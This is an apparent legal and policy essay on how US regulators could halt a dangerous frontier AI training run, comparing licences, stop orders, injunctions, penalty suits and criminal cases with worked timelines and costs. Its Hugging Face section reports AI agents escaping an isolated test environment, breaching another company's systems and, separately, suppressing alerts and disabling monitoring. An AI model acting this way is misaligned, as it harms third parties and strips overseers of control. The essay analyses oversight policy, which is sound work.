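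Justice Neil Gorsuch has questioned whether courts should tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), he wrote that civil penalties are often harsher than many criminal ones. If more justices adopted his view, a vague law with a $20 million daily penalty would be at serious risk of being struck down.

### What an agency may decide for itself

Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently what "imminent catastrophic risk" means. But Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by authorising it to define a term, as the Kill Switch Act does for covered companies and technology.

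The FRONTIER Act gives its regulator much less discretion. The regulator may raise the compute and spending thresholds but has no express power to lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the regulator could not cover those models by reinterpreting the statute, and Congress would have to amend it.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. That would help a secretary defend a forecast about an unfinished model, provided the department had real expertise and explained its reasoning. Courts would probably not defer to a short letter without evidence.

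Even an agency with clear authority may be slow to use it. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a significant rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards. With 30 to 60 days for comments, the process can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Approval of a new information form can take up to 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. A complete exemption would remove a useful check, so a better compromise might be a temporary rule that takes effect at once and expires unless the agency completes the normal process.

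### Do civil labels evade criminal safeguards?

Critics of civil enforcement object that it lets the government inflict serious harm without the protections of a criminal trial. An official could close a company's main project on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction. Kenneth Mann, a legal scholar, argued in *Punitive Civil Sanctions* (1992) that such penalties fall between civil and criminal law and need procedural protections of their own.

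Civil investigations can also help prosecutors. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court generally allowed prosecutors to use answers that a company's officers had given in a civil case, unless the government had acted in bad faith. If an engineer explains a failed test to a regulator, prosecutors might later use that explanation against the engineer at trial. Congress could limit this by barring prosecutors from using truthful safety reports against the people who made them.

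Courts usually reply that the safeguards required depend on what someone stands to lose. In the Superfund case, General Electric cited a decision about a Louisiana commission that publicly accused named people of crimes. The D.C. Circuit answered that the clean-up orders were "entirely civil" and did not brand anyone a criminal. A stop order is also easier to reverse than a prison sentence, because a developer stopped by mistake can load its saved weights and continue.

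That reply is convincing for a pause of a few days, but it weakens as the order continues, especially for a small company. A start-up with $300 million in the bank that pays $144 million a month for chips would run out of money in about nine weeks if it could not use the chips for anything else. Its model might still be stored on a server, but the company would no longer exist to resume the run. A ten-year ban from the industry would also be hard to undo, because an engineer could lose most of a career.

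Congress could require stronger proof as a pause lengthens and the loss it causes grows. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to indefinite psychiatric commitment in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), where it required clear and convincing evidence. For AI, the government might need adequate evidence for the first 45 days, a preponderance of the evidence for the next 90, and clear and convincing evidence for any renewal after that. A secretary could still act quickly on a warning sign, but would have to use the pause to find out whether the danger was real.

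## One training run followed through each route

A developer starts a 100-day training run on day 0. The run uses the cluster from the earlier examples, with 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour and perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It will cost $480 million, pass 10²⁶ operations on day 29 and finish at about 3.5 × 10²⁶. On day 30, testers find that the partly trained model can break into a realistic copy of a bank's network without help. Managers want to continue, and one tester decides to tell someone outside the company.

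A hundred days is a realistic length, though perhaps a little short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 90 for xAI's Grok 3, which also used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to a separate Epoch analysis of 38 models. If that trend has continued since Grok 3 came out in February 2025, a run in December 2026 would last about 165 days. Epoch expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Officials would have more time to stop a longer run, so 100 days is a demanding test.

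### How officials find out

The table shows when news of the run or the test result would reach an official. Some of these channels exist only in proposals.

| Channel | When the news arrives | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice or licence application | Before day 0 | The planned size of the run |
| Test report required by a licence | Day 31 | The test result |
| Whistleblower | Day 30 at the earliest | The test result, from one witness |
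| 72-hour incident report | Day 33 | The test result, if it counts as an incident |
| Monthly records from a cloud provider | About day 40 | The size of the run so far |
| 15-day incident report | Day 45 | The test result, if it counts as an incident |
| Quarterly inspection | Day 75 on average, day 120 at worst | Whatever the inspectors find |

Advance notice would tell officials that a very large run was coming, but somebody would still have to tell them about day 30. Cloud records have the same limit, and a developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it. The table's date for cloud records assumes a law that requires monthly reports and allows ten days for the paperwork, whereas SB 1047 would have made data centres show their records only on request. S. 5616, the Senate bill that lapsed in January 2025, has a section on overseeing rented computing infrastructure as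 well as frontier models.

Incident reports are of limited use here. New York's amended RAISE Act and California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require one, because an attack on a copy of a bank has hurt nobody. When a report is required, the RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Kill Switch Act also has a 15-day deadline, but it exempts structured testing. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have 72 hours to refer the case after concluding that the risk was imminent.

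The tester could therefore be the best source. SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they tell the authorities about a serious danger. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who used it. A tester who tried that channel first and waited for an update might not contact the state until day 60.

Inspectors find the alarming result late because they don't know when to come. If they visit every 90 days and the result is equally likely to occur on any day between visits, they find it 45 days late on average. Monthly visits would cut the average to 15 days.

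### Five timelines

Suppose the tester contacts the agency at once, officials confirm the account by day 33, and Congress has passed a licensing law and the FRONTIER Act. In the first row of the next table, the developer has a licence that requires it to pause for tests at 10²⁶ operations. In the other rows it has no licence, so officials can prove a violation as well as a danger.

| Route | Timeline | Does it act before day 100? |
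|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | Day 29: required pause. Day 30: tests. Day 31: report to the agency, which keeps the run paused | Yes, on day 29 |
| Stop order | Day 37: notice to the developer. Day 38: provisional order. Day 83: order expires unless the secretary makes it final | Yes, on day 38 |
| Restraining order and injunction | Day 42: complaint. Day 43: restraining order. Day 62: preliminary injunction | Yes, on day 43 |
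| Civil penalty suit | Day 151: complaint. About day 1,180: trial | No |
| Criminal case | Day 40: search. Day 213: charges. Between about day 440 and day 650: verdict or plea | Only through the search |

The licence condition is fastest because it requires the chips to stop before anyone knows the result. Without that pause, the usual notice and time to correct the problem might take ten days and delay the suspension until day 43.

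The stop order leaves 62 days of training undone. If the secretary does nothing more, the company can resume on day 83 and finish on day 145. A final order issued on day 82 would keep the run stopped until day 172.

The dates for the injunction come from *The Progressive*, in which the government got a restraining order ten days after the manuscript arrived and a preliminary injunction after 29 days. That was unusually fast, and the government already had a statute written for the purpose. Imperial County's case against the waste company took about six months. California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. At that pace, the complaint in this example would come on day 151, seven weeks after the run finished.

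The table uses the California pace for the penalty suit too, because officials who weren't trying to stop a run quickly would probably investigate before suing. The remaining delay is in court. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) gives a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial for civil cases in the year to 30 June 2026. In the District of Columbia the median was 66.4 months, which would put the trial almost six years after the run began. Most civil cases never reach trial, and the median time to close a case by any means was 6.9 months. We can infer little from that figure about a contested AI penalty, since only 737 of about 359,000 new civil cases concerned forfeitures or penalties.

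The criminal row assumes a six-month investigation before charges. The national median from filing to the end of a felony case was 7.4 months, but immigration offences made up nearly half of criminal filings, and those cases usually end quickly in guilty pleas. The median in Manhattan's federal court, which handles many complex fraud cases, was 14.3 months. A contested trial could take longer than either median. The search on day 40 could stop the run if agents seized the weights and chips.

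The dates depend heavily on when officials learn of the problem. Let D be the day they learn of it and r the number of days they then need to get a binding order. A route stops the run only if

D + r < 100

In this example r, the number of days from discovery to order, is 5 for the stop order, 10 for the restraining order and 29 for the preliminary injunction. If officials learned of the result from a quarterly inspection on day 75, they could still get a stop order on day 80 or a restraining order on day 85. The preliminary injunction would come on day 104, so they would have to renew the restraining order to keep the run stopped until then. A 118-day investigation would finish too late no matter when during the run officials learned of the result.

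Even by day 38, the company has saved weights that can attack a bank, so officials would need to secure those files as well.

### If the alarm is false

Suppose the testers mistakenly left a working password in the copied network, and the model simply used it. An outside team repeats the test and finds the error after ten days.

Each idle day costs $4.8 million in chips. If a three-month lead over rivals is worth $1 billion, as in the earlier example, each day of delay also costs about $11 million in lost advantage. The total is then roughly $16 million a day.

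Under the licence, the run stops on day 29, the retest begins on day 31, and the run resumes on day 41. The 12-day halt costs about $190 million. The restraining order lasts 19 days, from day 43 until the injunction hearing on day 62, when the judge learns of the mistake, and costs about $300 million. The stop order halts the run for 24 days and costs about $380 million, because the retest ends on day 48 and the secretary then has 14 days to answer the company's application to lift the order. If the secretary let the order run for its full 45 days, it would cost about $715 million.

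The penalty suit costs almost nothing because officials would discover the mistake long before day 151. But a criminal search could be expensive if agents took the chips on day 40 and the company had to ask a judge to return them.

These estimates are probably too high for a large company. Epoch AI separates what developers spend on final training runs from the rest of their research computing, and a halted developer could move some of its chips to other experiments. A start-up with one project would have fewer other uses for its chips.

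Whether the price is acceptable depends on the harm. If ignoring a true alarm would cost the public $100 billion, officials could order about 260 mistaken 24-day halts for every disaster they prevented and still break even. If it would cost $1 billion, they could afford only two. A permanent government team that could retest in five days instead of ten would save about $80 million per false alarm, which would probably pay for the team.

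### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do, according to a technical report by OpenAI. Agents running on the models got out of the isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The main dates were:

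- **May to early July:** agents used one of OpenAI's internal servers in unexpected ways and eventually caused an outage.
- **9 to 13 July:** the attack took place, on the dates that Hugging Face gave and Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI dates the breach itself to 11 to 13 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent earlier that week.
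- **19 and 20 July:** OpenAI noticed the behaviour, traced it to Hugging Face and told the company.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- **26 August:** the company published a full account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The attack had ended days before OpenAI learned of it, and no official could have stopped it with an order. This is true whether OpenAI noticed the attack itself or, as the California Attorney General's Office alleges, first heard of it from Hugging Face.

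Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped either. If the breach had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline starting on 19 July would have expired on 22 July and a 15-day deadline on 3 August. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly before either date. The important delay came earlier, because OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing.

Of the tools compared here, only a licence condition could plausibly have prevented the breach. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the agents' conduct as unsafe. A regulator could have required the company to use similar monitoring during internal tests and to report whenever agents misused its own systems. Such a report in May would have given officials about two months to act. No American law imposed either requirement.

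Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would have been the best proposed power once the breach was known, because it covers internal use. On 26 July, five days after OpenAI's announcement, the Secretary of Commerce might have ordered the company to suspend similar tests. But the secretary would have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, so the argument would have rested on what they might attack next. The Kill Switch Act, which the US House of Representatives received on 23 July, might not have applied because it exempts testing.

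State officials had to use general law. Fifteen states joined the August letter to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The lawsuit came 126 days after the attack ended, which is longer than the whole training run in the example.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged violations (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If a judge counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents, the combined penalty would be $3.5 million. Counting each of the 17,600 actions that Fortune reports would raise it to $88 million, still less than a fifth of the cost of the example run. The order to change OpenAI's testing is therefore likely to matter more than the penalty.

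A criminal case looks unlikely to succeed. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The main federal hacking law generally requires someone to gain access intentionally or knowingly, and OpenAI's staff apparently did neither. The FBI declined to comment on 23 July, as Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

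### Signs that a route is failing

Late reports are the easiest sign to measure. An official can record when each incident happened, when the company noticed it and when the state learned of it. Hugging Face reported an incident five days before the developer did. If outsiders keep reporting first, the developer's monitoring is poor or its staff are withholding information.

The official should also compare what a company tells different audiences. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to California's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, and it answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company may also report no incidents because it failed to detect them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring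 (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Inspectors should therefore occasionally stage a harmless incident to see whether anyone reports it.

A developer could split one training run into several projects that each stay just below the compute threshold. The company in the example could stop on day 28, at about 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and start a "new" run from the saved weights. Four such runs would cover the full 100 days without any one of them reaching 10²⁶. Frontier developers train too few models for an unusual cluster of runs below the limit to be reliable evidence of splitting, though it would be good evidence in a large industry. It would be better to check where each run's starting weights came from and add up the computing power used to produce them. Steady electricity use across the supposed gap between two runs would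 be another warning sign.

A company can appear to obey an order by sending its confirmation on time while moving the work elsewhere. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips can draw well over 100 megawatts, so power use should drop noticeably when training stops, unless the company uses the chips for other work. If power use hasn't dropped, inspectors should look for weights saved after the date of the order. They should also check whether a subsidiary has rented a similar cluster and whether the same engineers are working on a model with a different name.

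Prompt payment of a penalty can also be a bad sign. New York's daily charge for developing without a filing would total about 0.02 percent of the example run's cost, and a company might pay it and still not file. The official should check whether the company repeats the violation on its next run. If it does, the penalty is too small, and a rise in the agency's income from fines may only mean that the same companies keep paying.
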